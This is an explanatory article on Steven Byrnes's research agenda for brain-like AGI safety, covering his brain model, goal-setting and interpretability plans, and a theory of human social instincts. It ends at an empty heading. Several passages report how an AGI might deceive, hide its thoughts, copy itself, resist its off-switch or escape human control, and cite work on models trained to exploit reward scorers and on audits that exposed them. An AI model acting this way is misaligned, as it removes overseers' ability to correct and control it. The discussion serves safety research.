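# Steven Byrnes's 2021 research agenda update on brain-like AGI safety

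## The 2021 questions and the picture of the brain behind them

Steven Byrnes published "Research agenda update", a blog post about AI safety, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. LessWrong's *Research Agendas* page lists its date as 6 August 2021. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes as "a physicist turned AI safety researcher".

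The post is about brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, and brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version whose learning and motivation algorithms resemble the human brain's in outline, without copying its neurons. Byrnes considers this a plausible way for engineers to reach AGI and wants to know beforehand how they could make the result safe. In August 2021, five months into a new job, Byrnes published a work plan so that readers could object to it. The plan starts with six "intermediate problems to solve", which appear here in their original order and under their original names.

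1. "The 1st-Person Problem". Examples of other people's conduct are cheap: anyone can find a video in which Alice deceives Bob and label it "deception". Designers need something else, namely an AGI for which "I am deceiving Bob" is a very bad thing. They could label the system's own actions instead, but then they would have to catch it deceiving someone first. Byrnes wanted a way to turn third-person examples into first-person ones.
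2. "The meta-problem of consciousness". People declare themselves conscious and write papers about how puzzling that is. Some chain of events in the brain produces those words, and Byrnes expected that tracing it would go most of the way to explaining consciousness. When someone truthfully says "I am wearing a watch", one link in the chain is an actual watch.
3. "The meta-problem of suffering". The same approach applies to talk of suffering, with the practical aim of working out which AI algorithms suffer.
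4. "What's the API of the telencephalon?" An API, or application programming interface, is the fixed set of channels through which one program can address another. The telencephalon is the large forebrain region that includes the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Byrnes had assumed that the brainstem, at the base of the brain, influences it through a single reward signal, and then found a number of other channels.
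5. "Understand human social instincts well enough to implement them in code". These are the innate reactions behind compassion, friendship, spite and the wish to be liked.
6. "Learned world-models with hardcoded pieces". An AGI that learns everything for itself ends up with concepts that nobody has labelled. Programmers might want to insert a few ready-made ones, such as a model of what a human being is. If the system applied that model too widely, it could end up trading the welfare of people against that of teddy bears. If it ignored the model and built its own, any concern for people that depended on the inserted version would lapse.

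The post then lists Byrnes's immediate reading plans. The first two topics were "consciousness studies", mostly for hints on the 1st-Person Problem, and the chemical signals that the brainstem sends upward, such as acetylcholine and serotonin. The third was Byrnes's own theory that dopamine in some brain areas works as a teaching signal for supervised learning, in which a predictor improves by comparing its guesses with correct answers. Byrnes wanted to firm this up before going further, for fear of piling one speculative theory on another.

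One reader asked why the 1st-Person Problem was a problem, since a machine that understood deception in others and noticed its own similarity to them would surely disapprove of its own deceptions. Byrnes replied that a person can think it good for spiders to eat flies, and can imagine being a spider, without coming to want to eat a fly. Understanding another's position does not by itself change one's goals. Designers may even want a double standard, with an AGI that never deceives anyone but does not step in every time one bystander misleads another.

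Byrnes soon changed his vocabulary. In his later writing, he mostly replaced the 2021 post's "telencephalon" with "Learning Subsystem", a wider term that also includes the cerebellum. He came to call the brainstem and hypothalamus (a small region just above the brainstem that regulates hunger, hormones and much else) the "Steering Subsystem". He now calls the "plan assessors" of 2021 "thought assessors".

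### Two subsystems

The question about the API depends on a division of the brain that Byrnes set out at length in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts. On this account, more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which together make up most of the Learning Subsystem. The genome specifies their general wiring and learning rules but not their content. Their output is noise early in life and becomes useful only through experience. The cortex, for instance, finds patterns in sensory input, then patterns among those patterns, and gradually builds a world-model, which is a web of concepts and predictions about the world and the self.

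The Steering Subsystem's circuits, by contrast, come from the genome more or less ready to run. On Byrnes's reading of the research, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to under-nourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Some circuits work without any learning. In mice, a dark shape that expands in the upper field of view, as a diving bird would, makes the animal flee through a direct connection within the brainstem.

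The mouse does not use its visual cortex for this, even though the cortex is much better at vision, because the cortex learns from scratch. The genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent an approaching bird, or whether any will, so an innate reaction needs an innate detector. Byrnes therefore expects each subsystem to have its own sensory processing, and finds that it does. Vision goes both to the visual cortex and to a cruder processor in the brainstem, and taste is divided in the same way. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of clumsy evolution, but Byrnes would deliberately build it into an AGI.

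The division also accounts for differences between species. A squirrel and a person may have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but they have different innate drives, the genetically specified signals that make some things good or bad for an animal. As a result, the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the person learns to seek colleagues' approval.

Signals run both ways between the subsystems, in a cycle that Byrnes estimates at roughly five thoughts a second. The cortex settles on a thought, which may be a perception, a memory or a plan. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of thought assessors then score it. Each has learned to predict one outcome of the thought, such as a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps, and one of them estimates how good the thought is overall. The scores go to the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits have no access to the thought itself but can respond to a fixed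 set of scores. These circuits combine the scores with direct information about pain, hunger and the like, and send back a signal that Byrnes calls valence. A thought with positive valence persists and can start to control behaviour, while one with negative valence is replaced by another. The Steering Subsystem also sends back corrections, which adjust an assessor's future predictions if, for example, it predicted a mild reaction and a strong one followed.

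### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Byrnes calls this arrangement a "weird variant of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series halfway point*. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward and punishment. For example, a child who touches a hot stove does not do it again. In software, a reward function scores how good or bad the learner's current situation is, and in the brain, innate drives do this. "Model-based" means that the learner can also predict what would follow from an action and search among the predictions before acting, so the child can avoid the stove by thinking about it. The actor is the component that chooses what to do. The critic has learned to estimate how well things will turn out, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the reward itself.

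In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the cortex supplies both the actor and the model, and it selects thoughts as well as movements. The critic is the assessor that estimates overall goodness.

The setup is "weird" in several ways. Textbook rewards depend on the state of the world and the action taken, but here they also depend on what the animal is thinking. A textbook critic produces one number, while this one works alongside many other predictors. The Steering Subsystem normally returns the critic's guess unchanged, but it can substitute its own value. Byrnes gives the example of an animal that has learned to expect something nasty from a cue for very salty water. When its body runs short of salt, the critic's guess is still "bad", but another assessor predicts the taste of salt, and the innate circuits turn that prediction, together with the salt shortage, into a strongly positive valence.

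The comparison matters for safety because designers would have to decide what reward function to give a brain-like AGI. Its source code would have a place for one, and programmers could write anything there. Byrnes argues that with the wrong code, the system would grow up callously indifferent to human welfare, however well it understood people. This all depends on a hypothesis about the brain that Byrnes presents as personal belief rather than neuroscience consensus, and many researchers reject learning from scratch outright.

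### From a taste to a plan

In the seventh post of the series, Byrnes traces a desire for prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, from the taste of the first bite to a call to a bakery two years later.

Before that bite, the eater's cortex already has a concept of the cake, and the assessors predict a mildly pleasant reaction. When the taste signals reach the brainstem, innate circuits respond with salivation, hormones, a change in heart rate and strongly positive valence. The prediction was too low, so the brainstem sends corrections up and the assessors adjust. From now on they react whenever the pattern for "myself eating prinsesstårta" becomes active in the world-model. Nothing in the genome refers to Swedish cake, but a learned concept now triggers an innate response to taste. Byrnes calls this step credit assignment, a term from machine learning.

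The eater's liking for the cake leads to a plan through a learning process that resembles temporal difference learning. In that kind of learning, a predictor trains partly on its own later predictions, so whatever usually comes before a good outcome gradually gains value. People often think idly about a thing before they work out how to get it, then settle on a definite plan, and then get it. Byrnes supposes that the assessors learn this pattern early in life. Once the cake seems good, the thoughts that lead to it seem good too, and each step towards getting it raises valence slightly. Since the brain keeps thoughts that raise valence and drops those that lower it, idle thought tends to lead to planning, and planning to action.

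This is the loosest part of the account, and Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of it. An earlier version tied the rise in valence to how strongly the concept of eating the cake was active. A reader, Eli Tyre, pointed out that a vivid daydream of eating cake probably activates the concept far more than looking up a cash machine on a map does, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes rewrote the passage in January 2026 and now leaves open what distinguishes a live plan from a fantasy. He says only that the cortex must contain some signal that does so, since people can tell the two apart, and that the assessors can learn to use it. This is a reasonable inference from introspection, but it leaves the step from wanting to planning without a known mechanism.

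The other assessors also influence the decision. Suppose the eater feels sick on the day they need to order the cake. The thought of calling the bakery gets a weak score on "will lead to eating", and the innate circuits combine that score with the nausea, which makes the thought a little repellent even though the cake won't arrive until next week. People usually make the call anyway, either because the critic's guess outweighs the disgust or because they think of themselves as someone who plans ahead, and that thought has its own valence.

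### Unlabelled patterns

Cake is an easy case because taste signals have a dedicated pathway to the brainstem, so an innate circuit can detect good food without the cortex and then train the assessors. Much of what people care about can't be detected this way because it has no dedicated pathway to the brainstem.

Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), the thirteenth post, gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics stings because it implies that the listener is stupid. Byrnes attributes the sting to an innate drive to feel liked or admired, whose circuit is in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But the insult exists only as a pattern of activity in the listener's cortex, which learned about Rita, politics and innuendo within one lifetime. The genome cannot connect that pattern to the circuit, for the same reason that the mouse cannot use its visual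 cortex to detect birds. To learn the connection, the brain would need a signal that marks the right answer, and some circuit would have to compute that signal without already understanding insults.

Byrnes uses "the symbol grounding problem" to mean the question of how fixed innate circuits can respond to concepts that exist only as unlabelled patterns learned later. The problem follows from the two-subsystem picture, because if the cortex had a built-in concept of contempt, evolution could attach the reaction to it. Byrnes concedes that one could take the problem as refuting learning from scratch, but he thinks brief, involuntary echoes of other people's feelings may supply the signal the innate circuits need.

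Programmers would face the same gap, which Byrnes illustrated in the discussion under the 2021 post with a robot watching someone soak lentils. The robot would contain only "Pattern 957823" and thousands of patterns like it, and a programmer who wanted it to care about the cook's intentions would first have to find which patterns represented them.

Byrnes's *Two paths forward* (2022), the twelfth post, describes two routes to a safe system. In controlled AGI, designers choose the system's goals directly and try to make it hold them. In social-instinct AGI, designers give the system innate drives adapted from human social instincts and rely on understanding how those drives produce goals.

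### From the August post to the series

Going by Byrnes's own account, the series began as the background section of a technical post, not as a write-up of the August questions. While drafting that post in late 2021, Byrnes realised that it relied on many private beliefs and terms that no reader would share. The background section grew into fifteen posts, which came out between January and May 2022 and took up nearly all of Byrnes's working time. They reorganised almost everything Byrnes had written on the subject since about 2019. The series is therefore linked to the August post by its content rather than its origin. Byrnes supports this in a note added to the August post five months after publication, which explains that most of the intervening time had not gone into progress on anything in that post.

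The opening post of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* defines the problem, posts 2 to 7 set out the neuroscience, and posts 8 to 15 apply it to AGI. Of the 2021 questions, the one about the telencephalon's API grew the most. It became posts 3 to 6, which also cover the theory about dopamine and supervised learning. Post 12 gives the motivation for studying social instincts, and post 13 discusses possible mechanisms. Post 14, on controlled AGI, covers the 1st-Person Problem as part of the question of where the training signals for an AGI's thought assessors would come from. Hardcoded pieces have no post of their own, and the closest successor to that question is a discussion, also in post 14, of whether anyone could prove what the entries in a learned world-model mean.

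The two questions about experience get almost no attention. In a short subsection of *Two paths forward*, Byrnes says that brain-like AGI would probably be conscious whichever route designers took, and that the topic will not come up again. That fits the low priority consciousness had in 2021. The omission of suffering is more surprising, because in August Byrnes expected to work on it soon, given its close ties to motivation.

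Byrnes has kept revising the series. In January 2026 he expanded his survey of who accepts and who rejects learning from scratch. He also added a warning against relying on interpretability (the study of what trained systems have learned) as a complete answer, an argument that the relative obedience of large language models would not carry over to brain-like AGI, and a tentative forecast of superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or possibly sooner or later.

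### The open problems after the 2026 revision

Post 15, the last in the series, lists research programmes, which Byrnes rates from one to five stars by how enthusiastic he is about them. The January 2026 revision increased the number of programmes from seven to eight.

| Programme | Stars | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| "Is Steve full of crap when he talks about neuroscience?" | 3 | Check the claims about the brain in posts 2 to 7 |
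| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | 5 | Find the innate circuits and how they lead to moral behaviour |
| Human-legible world-model | 3 | Build a large open-source web of knowledge to help people interpret an AGI's own |
| Secure sandbox for AGIs | 3 | Contain a system while its motives are still forming |
| Reward function design (new in 2026) | 4 | Study what reward functions should contain |
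| Edge cases and concept extrapolation | 5 | Keep concepts such as "helpful" sound in unfamiliar situations |
| Proofs about learned world-models | 5 | Establish rigorously what an AGI's concepts, and so its goals, refer to |
| "Solving the whole problem" | 5 | Join the pieces into one workable plan |

All the other research programmes depend on the one that checks whether Byrnes's neuroscience is right. Byrnes writes that if the neuroscience posts are wrong, readers should throw out the rest of the series too, and that to his knowledge nobody has yet written the careful, well-researched assessment that would settle the question. Three stars therefore seems a low rating for this programme.

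Byrnes put reward function design on the list because reinforcement learning researchers have put far more effort into maximising reward functions than into deciding what they should be. He counts only a few existing ideas for the latter, including curiosity drives, which reward a system for exploring, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. He wants to find dozens more, and he raises the rating to five stars for work aimed directly at alignment, meaning work on giving an AGI the motives its designers intended. Neuroscience has a similar imbalance. His impression is that many thousands of papers cover how the brain learns from rewards, and practically none directly address what the brain's reward function is. Experimenters can study learning in rats with just one thing the animals like and one they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks.

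Neither the 1st-Person Problem nor the question about suffering has its own entry. A high rating does not mean that Byrnes sees a way forward. Byrnes reports having no great ideas about edge cases, and gives the work on proofs five stars while commenting that it may be intractable.

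## Designing the goals directly and reading what the system has learned

The main attraction of controlled AGI is that programmers don't have to copy people. Human drives produce spite as well as compassion, and human judgement fails in familiar ways. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an example of poor judgement in a discussion with Byrnes under post 14. Someone invents a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether the design could also serve as a bomb. The inventor has good values but misses a question about how the world works. Wentworth wanted an AI that could work out what people value without copying the rest of their reasoning. He expected that an AI that reasoned like a human about everything else would eventually do "something catastrophically stupid".

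Another reader pointed out that engineers can stop a system halfway through training, test it and change it, whereas evolution can't pause a four-year-old to examine the child's brain. Designers could also choose a modest goal. Byrnes thinks it may be possible to build an AGI that wants only to design a better solar cell and has no interest in running the world.

In Byrnes's scheme, designers choose the system's goals mostly through the thought assessors. Assessors for sugar or goosebumps would be no use to an engineer, so post 14 proposes replacements. Some would score a plan for safety, for example on whether the system is being helpful or is tampering with its own code. Others would score progress on the task, such as reducing global warming. Byrnes would also add perhaps 30,000 more, one for every word in the dictionary, to show programmers what the system was thinking about. These would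 have no effect on decisions. He warns against simply adding up the scores that do affect decisions, because a plan that scored −10 for honesty and +1,000 for the climate would then beat a plan that scored 50 on both. He suggests minimum thresholds or strongly diminishing returns instead.

The difficulty is again the symbol grounding problem, because an assessor has to respond to the right concept among unlabelled patterns. Byrnes once asked a reader to imagine a world-model with 10 million nodes and a billion connections, in which a typical entry records that one numbered node implies another with strength 0.16209. That entry might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain hubcap. A plan would be a list of a few thousand numbered nodes, and the model's contents would keep changing as the system learned.

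### Reading and editing in the 2021 post

In the August post, Byrnes hoped to borrow methods from the brain's channels. Designers could send different rewards to different parts of an AGI, especially to parts that report to its supervisor. They could also use supervised learning to read and steer the system's thoughts. This second idea excited him most, provided someone could solve the 1st-Person Problem.

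In Post 14, Byrnes explains why that condition matters. He would welcome an AGI that dislikes being deceptive itself, but he would want to shut down one that dislikes it when *people* are deceptive, before it escaped human control and killed everyone. Labelled videos of other people teach the second attitude more naturally than the first, and labels on the AGI's own conduct can't distinguish "I said something dishonest" from "I got caught saying something dishonest".

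One reader thought that finding a system's concept of itself might not be too hard, and recalled a supporting experiment. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2021) found neurons tied to particular facts in a language model and changed the model's answers by altering those neurons. Byrnes later wrote a series on how people model themselves, partly to solve the 1st-Person Problem, but he ended up with only a vague idea and little hope that it would work.

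Another reader defended hardcoding parts of a model. He said engineers routinely build models in which programmers write some parts and machine learning fills in others, and that the fashion for learning everything could lead researchers to overlook this approach. Byrnes repeated his worry that the AGI would build its own concepts and ignore the supplied ones. The reader answered that in his designs a single node represented a huge part of the world, and the details were inside learned functions that nobody needed to decode. Byrnes had read the designs and still didn't see how they solved his problem.

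### Kosoy's fixed channels

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe learning, proposed in 2018 that an AI could learn values by demonstration. It would watch a person pursue their values and deduce the values from the behaviour. Byrnes's August post gave this as an example of a plan that seems to need a ready-made model of a human. Kosoy replied in the comments that a fixed channel for human actions might be enough. For example, the AI could look only at the person's Facebook posts.

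Byrnes conceded that an AI can learn to imitate someone without first finding that person in its world-model. He had been picturing a robot in a kitchen, but when a person types at a keyboard, every keystroke automatically counts as a deliberate human action, so supervised learning could predict what the person would type in any situation. The problem of finding the person returns when the AI has to infer what the person wants from what they would type. Kosoy suggested applying a mathematical definition of goal-directedness, but granted that this might require knowing how the person would act in situations the AI had never observed.

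Kosoy also pointed out that someone could hijack the channel, and that a perfect pointer to the human brain wouldn't help if someone had manipulated the human. The suggested remedy was to quantilize imitation. A quantilizer considers the actions an imitated person might take and picks at random from the best few per cent, instead of searching for the best possible action. If it draws from the top tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the person, so strange and harmful actions stay rare. But that limit applies to a single choice, and over six choices in a row the factor can reach a million. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* similarly objects that quantilizing is safe while it amounts to slightly lucky imitation, but that repeated steps can produce an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviour to serve its own purposes.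 The commenter adds that one of Kosoy's schemes avoids this by relying on the human to judge the expected results.

Byrnes was more worried that imitation would not be enough to do what AGI needs to do. To find a new way of thinking about alignment, a mind has to explore ideas that nobody has shown it, and he thinks this takes a system that is pursuing a goal. Such a system might also try to seize control of its off-switch. Kosoy wanted to separate defining a safe system from finding an algorithm that provably meets the definition, and took brains and deep learning as evidence that suitable algorithms exist. Byrnes replied that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain, or for the Go program AlphaGo. He expected any such proof to include a lemma stating that the algorithm is aligned, which would make the rest of the proof unnecessary. Kosoy found this circular, since the lemma would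 itself seem to be a performance guarantee, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

### The "human flourishing" example

A reader of post 14 told Byrnes that rewarding an AGI for human flourishing wouldn't work, because Byrnes had no idea how to find that concept in its world-model. Byrnes responded with what he called a "lousy way" to do it. The AGI watches lots of YouTube videos in which people have labeled, second by second, good examples of human flourishing and moments when someone says those words. The labels act as correct answers for a thought assessor, which should end up most strongly linked to the matching concept in the world-model. The programmers then deploy the system and reward each thought according to how strongly it activates the assessor.

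Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) reaches the same goal by direct editing. The programmers wait until the AGI has learned the concept, find the neural activity that goes with it and give that activity a very high value, perhaps setting everything else to zero. Byrnes compares this to someone who hears their hero declare that the moon is awesome, and who then collects moon trading cards and opposes any supervillain who wants to blow the moon up. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so the thought of a moon poster gains some value from "moon".

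Byrnes rejects the worry that the AGI would trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would need a plan to deceive itself and would judge that plan by its current values. Someone who loves the moon, for example, gains nothing by coming to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon.

Byrnes takes other failures more seriously. The assessor might learn to detect people *saying* "human flourishing", or saying it in a YouTube video. He proposes that researchers study when the candidate neurons fire and what they connect to before relying on them. The AGI might also need some training in a robot body to learn that the real world is real and videos are not, which could put its makers at a disadvantage against competitors.

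The edit must also come after the AGI understands flourishing but before it is able and willing to hide its thoughts or copy itself elsewhere. Byrnes hopes that such a period exists, and that containing the system or starting with passive learning would help. Setting every other value to zero is also a problem, because an AGI that saw no value in charging its battery would have to work out the reason to do it each time. In practice, then, useful habits need some value of their own. But the code has no basic distinction between means and ends, and on reflection the system might come to prefer the means.

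Even if all this goes well and the assessor picks out the right concept, "human flourishing" is still a loose bundle of associations, and a powerful AGI would look for whatever future matched it best. It might stop society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse, or replace people with an endless game of *The Sims*. As the system learned more, the associations could stop fitting together, or a frozen assessor could end up pointing at something unrelated. Byrnes can imagine results ranging from a pretty awesome future to human extinction, and doesn't know how to narrow that down. He still called this the least bad plan he knew of if somebody published a dangerous brain-like algorithm tomorrow.

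### When the concept breaks down

One response is to keep refining the concept as the world changes and the system learns, which the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. The first step is to detect when a concept has stopped working, and Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could do this. It could watch for assessors whose outputs become uncertain or conflict in new ways, for a predicted reward that flips between good and bad as the system considers different sides of a plan, or for a world-model that has settled into a state to which it assigns a very low probability.

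Deciding what the system should do next is much harder. Under a conservative design, the monitor would give any doubtful thought a negative valence, so the AGI would drop it. The likely failure is an AGI that does nothing, which is safe unless it is in charge of something that requires action, such as a crashing plane. Byrnes expects that programmers would then turn the caution down until the AGI did something useful, and nobody knows whether enough caution would remain.

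The monitor could instead stop the system and ask people to decide. Byrnes doubts that they would have the staff, speed or tools to keep up. People can look at a picture that confuses an image classifier, but an AGI's confusing thought may not be in a form they can inspect. A third possibility is an AGI that wants to ask for guidance, as a helpful person would. It could get better at spotting doubtful cases, but the safeguard would depend on the same motivation system it was meant to check, because "ask for guidance" is itself a learned concept. Its meaning can become unclear when, for example, the supervisor is drunk or the question is leading.

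Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that a roughly helpful AGI would correct its own remaining faults because it would want to be the kind of AGI people want. Byrnes thinks that some errors would not correct themselves, such as a drift in the AGI's idea of what it means for someone to want something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, is far more pessimistic than Christiano and expects powerful AGIs to care about outcomes in a way that would stop them from accepting correction. Byrnes rejects that too, because an AGI could also care about things besides outcomes, but he leans towards pessimism. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes still called his two alignment plans "sketchy" and listed concept extrapolation among the year's lines of work.

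### How far interpretability can help

These plans would all be safer if people could read the world-model directly. Wentworth gives a reason to expect that they can. He argues that natural concepts summarise information that is repeated in many places. For example, light readings taken at different spots in the same area rise and fall together, and "daytime" summarises what they have in common. An AGI should find such concepts useful for the same reasons people do. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* expresses a similar hope about corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction. If corrigibility is a natural concept, researchers may be able to find it in the AI's world-model and make it the AI's goal.

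Byrnes supports this research but argued in January 2026 that nobody should rely on it alone. Some entries may be impossible to explain, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. Even if careful study can explain one entry, there will be millions, and the system will keep changing them as it runs. A company that keeps pausing its AGI to look inside will lose to a less careful one.

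Results from language models weaken the argument from scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to break down the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into "features", without human labels. Their largest version had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active at a time on average. Many matched recognisable concepts, including deception. When the researchers held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. But roughly 65 per cent of the 34 million features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a large sample of text. And although the model could list every London borough, the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. A search like this could easily miss a concept that a designer needed.

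In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to reading a goal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability along with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. This is good evidence that such access can help expose a bad motive.

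Changing behaviour by editing concepts has proved less reliable than the bridge example suggests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. Written instructions steered the models better than any method that altered their internal activity. This helps little with brain-like AGI, because designers can't assume that the system will want to follow instructions.

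All these researchers studied models that stayed fixed, but a brain-like AGI would edit its world-model with every thought. At five thoughts a second, the rate Byrnes uses, a reviewer who took a minute over each thought would need five hours to check one minute of the AGI's thinking. One reader suggested automating the check by running each plan forward inside the world-model and rejecting any that killed large numbers of people. Byrnes asked how the program would recognise those deaths in a list of unlabelled nodes. Feature-finding methods offer a partial answer, but someone would have to keep the features up to date as the system learned. Even if that worked, the checks would slow the system down, and a competitor could choose not to run them.

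## Giving the system drives modelled on human social instincts

Controlled AGI requires engineers to find the right concept in a learned world-model and keep track of it as the model changes. Human brains do something similar without engineers. A newborn has no concept of a friend or an insult, and nobody labels those patterns in the child's cortex, yet most children grow up to care about at least some other people. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, some set of innate circuits must produce this concern, and researchers could in principle work out how. The strongest argument for social-instinct AGI is that a working mechanism already exists. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) adds that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably are too, and if people aren't, no plan will help.

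Byrnes's modest conclusion from this is that safety researchers need a science for predicting which goals a system will end up with, given its innate drives and upbringing. Humans are the obvious test case because anyone can observe how people grow up and what they want as adults, but nobody has written down their innate drives. Writing them down would give the science one real example, though Byrnes expects the predictions to remain very hard. His bolder conclusion is that engineers could adapt some of these drives for an AGI and leave out others, such as bloodlust and the desire for status.

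Byrnes also describes how this work would reach an actual AGI. He expects developers to try whatever reward function gives impressive results, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and try again. At some level of capability, this trial and error becomes catastrophically dangerous. If the developers notice in time, they may search the literature for a better reward function, and Byrnes wants them to find one.

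### From dark blobs to another person's feelings

Byrnes's proposed mechanism starts with crude detectors. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, processes vision at low resolution. On his reading of the research, its face detector responds to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. He expects people to have similar detectors for voices, gaits and touch, because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species, for example when they mate, fight or huddle. He proposes that these detectors all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem that means "another person", and guesses that this signal is in one of the small cell groups of the medial preoptic hypothalamus.

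A blob detector can train a circuit to recognise a particular individual, even though the detector itself can't tell individuals apart. Post 13 uses goslings as an example. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on an object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that when the bird's crude visual system detects something mother-like, it sends a correction to a thought assessor, which learns to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. The corrections stop after the critical period, leaving the gosling with an assessor for one particular animal. Innate circuits can then use the assessor's output. Goslings also imprint on boots and boxes, which is consistent with a crude detector. Byrnes offers this account only as practice with the algorithm and hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

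The same kind of training lets an innate reaction spread to ideas. Someone whose brainstem reacts to a scuttling spider also learns to react when told that a spider is behind them. Similarly, the "another person" signal can come on when someone thinks about an absent friend.

However, the assessor has to learn from the right thought. Suppose a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift. If the assessor updated on the daydream, the person would start to find her alarming. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by controlling attention and the rate of learning. It pulls attention to the spider and lets the assessor learn only while the person is attending to what they see. In an exchange Byrnes posted under the article, a critic asked whether a spider on an exercise bike would then make someone afraid of exercise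 bikes. Byrnes agreed that it would, very slightly. The bike, the basement and the lighting would each become weak evidence of danger, and later encounters with harmless bikes would presumably cancel the effect.

Social instincts that depend on other people's feelings are harder to explain, because the brainstem can't detect those feelings directly. In post 13, Byrnes started from the idea that "his stomach is getting punched" and "my stomach is getting punched" activate some of the same patterns in the cortex. An assessor that has learned to predict a cringe will therefore respond to both, though more weakly to the first. Byrnes calls this response a "transient empathetic simulation". It is fast and involuntary, and unlike ordinary empathy it need not lead to kindness. In schadenfreude, a simulation of someone's unhappiness makes the observer happy.

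This account had a gap. Each time the observer sees a punch and doesn't feel one, the brainstem ought to correct the assessor, and after enough corrections the echo would disappear. The 2024 version fills the gap with the same two controls, attention and learning rate. When someone sees a friend smile, it works like this:

1. Over the years, the cortex has sorted the person's own bodily feelings into concepts such as "pleasure", and has learned that pleasure goes with smiling.
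2. Whenever the person attends to their own feelings, an assessor learns that the "pleasure" concept predicts the brain's innate pleasure signal. It learns at no other time.
3. When the friend appears, the brainstem turns attention towards the friend and, for a fraction of a second, away from the person's own body. The "pleasure" concept no longer has to match what the body feels, so the friend's smile can weakly activate it.
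4. The assessor responds to the concept as usual. Because it isn't learning at that moment, the mismatch with the person's own state doesn't train the response away.

The Steering Subsystem now receives "another person" and "pleasure" together. An innate circuit can treat that combination as "this person seems pleased" without any understanding of friends or smiles. This is Byrnes's proposed solution to the symbol grounding problem. The abstract of his 26-page preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026), lists the same main parts: visual detection in the superior colliculus, supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem control of attention and learning rates.

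If the account is right, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. A person can work out that someone is looking at a saxophone, but no innate circuit could use that information. Byrnes thinks this fits everyday experience.

A reader proposed a simpler theory, in which people have innate detectors for facial expressions. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which is a good argument against faces as the main source of those intuitions. The reader then suggested that other cues could play the same role, including ones blind people can hear, such as a higher-pitched voice.

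### Learning to want someone's approval

Suppose an employee's boss, Zoe, makes eye contact and smiles. The employee's brainstem detects the eye contact, and their arousal (alertness, heart rate and so on) jumps more than it would for a neighbour, because more depends on how things go with a boss. The employee's attention moves to Zoe, and the Steering Subsystem registers that she seems pleased.

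The employee's reaction then depends on another innate variable, which records whether the employee regards Zoe as a friend or an enemy. If Zoe is a friend, her pleasure produces positive valence, and high arousal makes it stronger. If Zoe is an enemy, the sign flips, so her pleasure is unpleasant and her misery is welcome. Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit".

So far, this explains only why the employee would want Zoe to be happy. But when Zoe makes eye contact, she is almost certainly thinking about the employee. The circuit is therefore most active when Zoe's feelings are about the employee, and over many such moments the assessors learn to favour thoughts in which Zoe thinks well of the employee. Eventually, hearing from a colleague that Zoe was impressed is enough, even when she isn't in the room. The same process in reverse would explain why Rita's remark about politics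 stings.

Byrnes hadn't expected one circuit to explain both compassion and the wish to be liked. If it does, the two should correlate across the population, and in his experience they don't. He explains this with an imaginary woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit is mostly active when people are thinking about her, so she learns to want admiration more than other people's happiness. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they readily notice others but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He also predicts, but hasn't checked, that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion.

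For now, the case rests mostly on introspection, and Byrnes has already changed the theory to fit it. He used to think people crave approval from those they admire, but now thinks they crave it from anyone with whom an interaction feels important. One of his examples, which either version of the theory would explain, is his nine-year-old, who tries hard to impress his parents but didn't care that a visiting four-year-old idolised him.

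### The evidence from rodents

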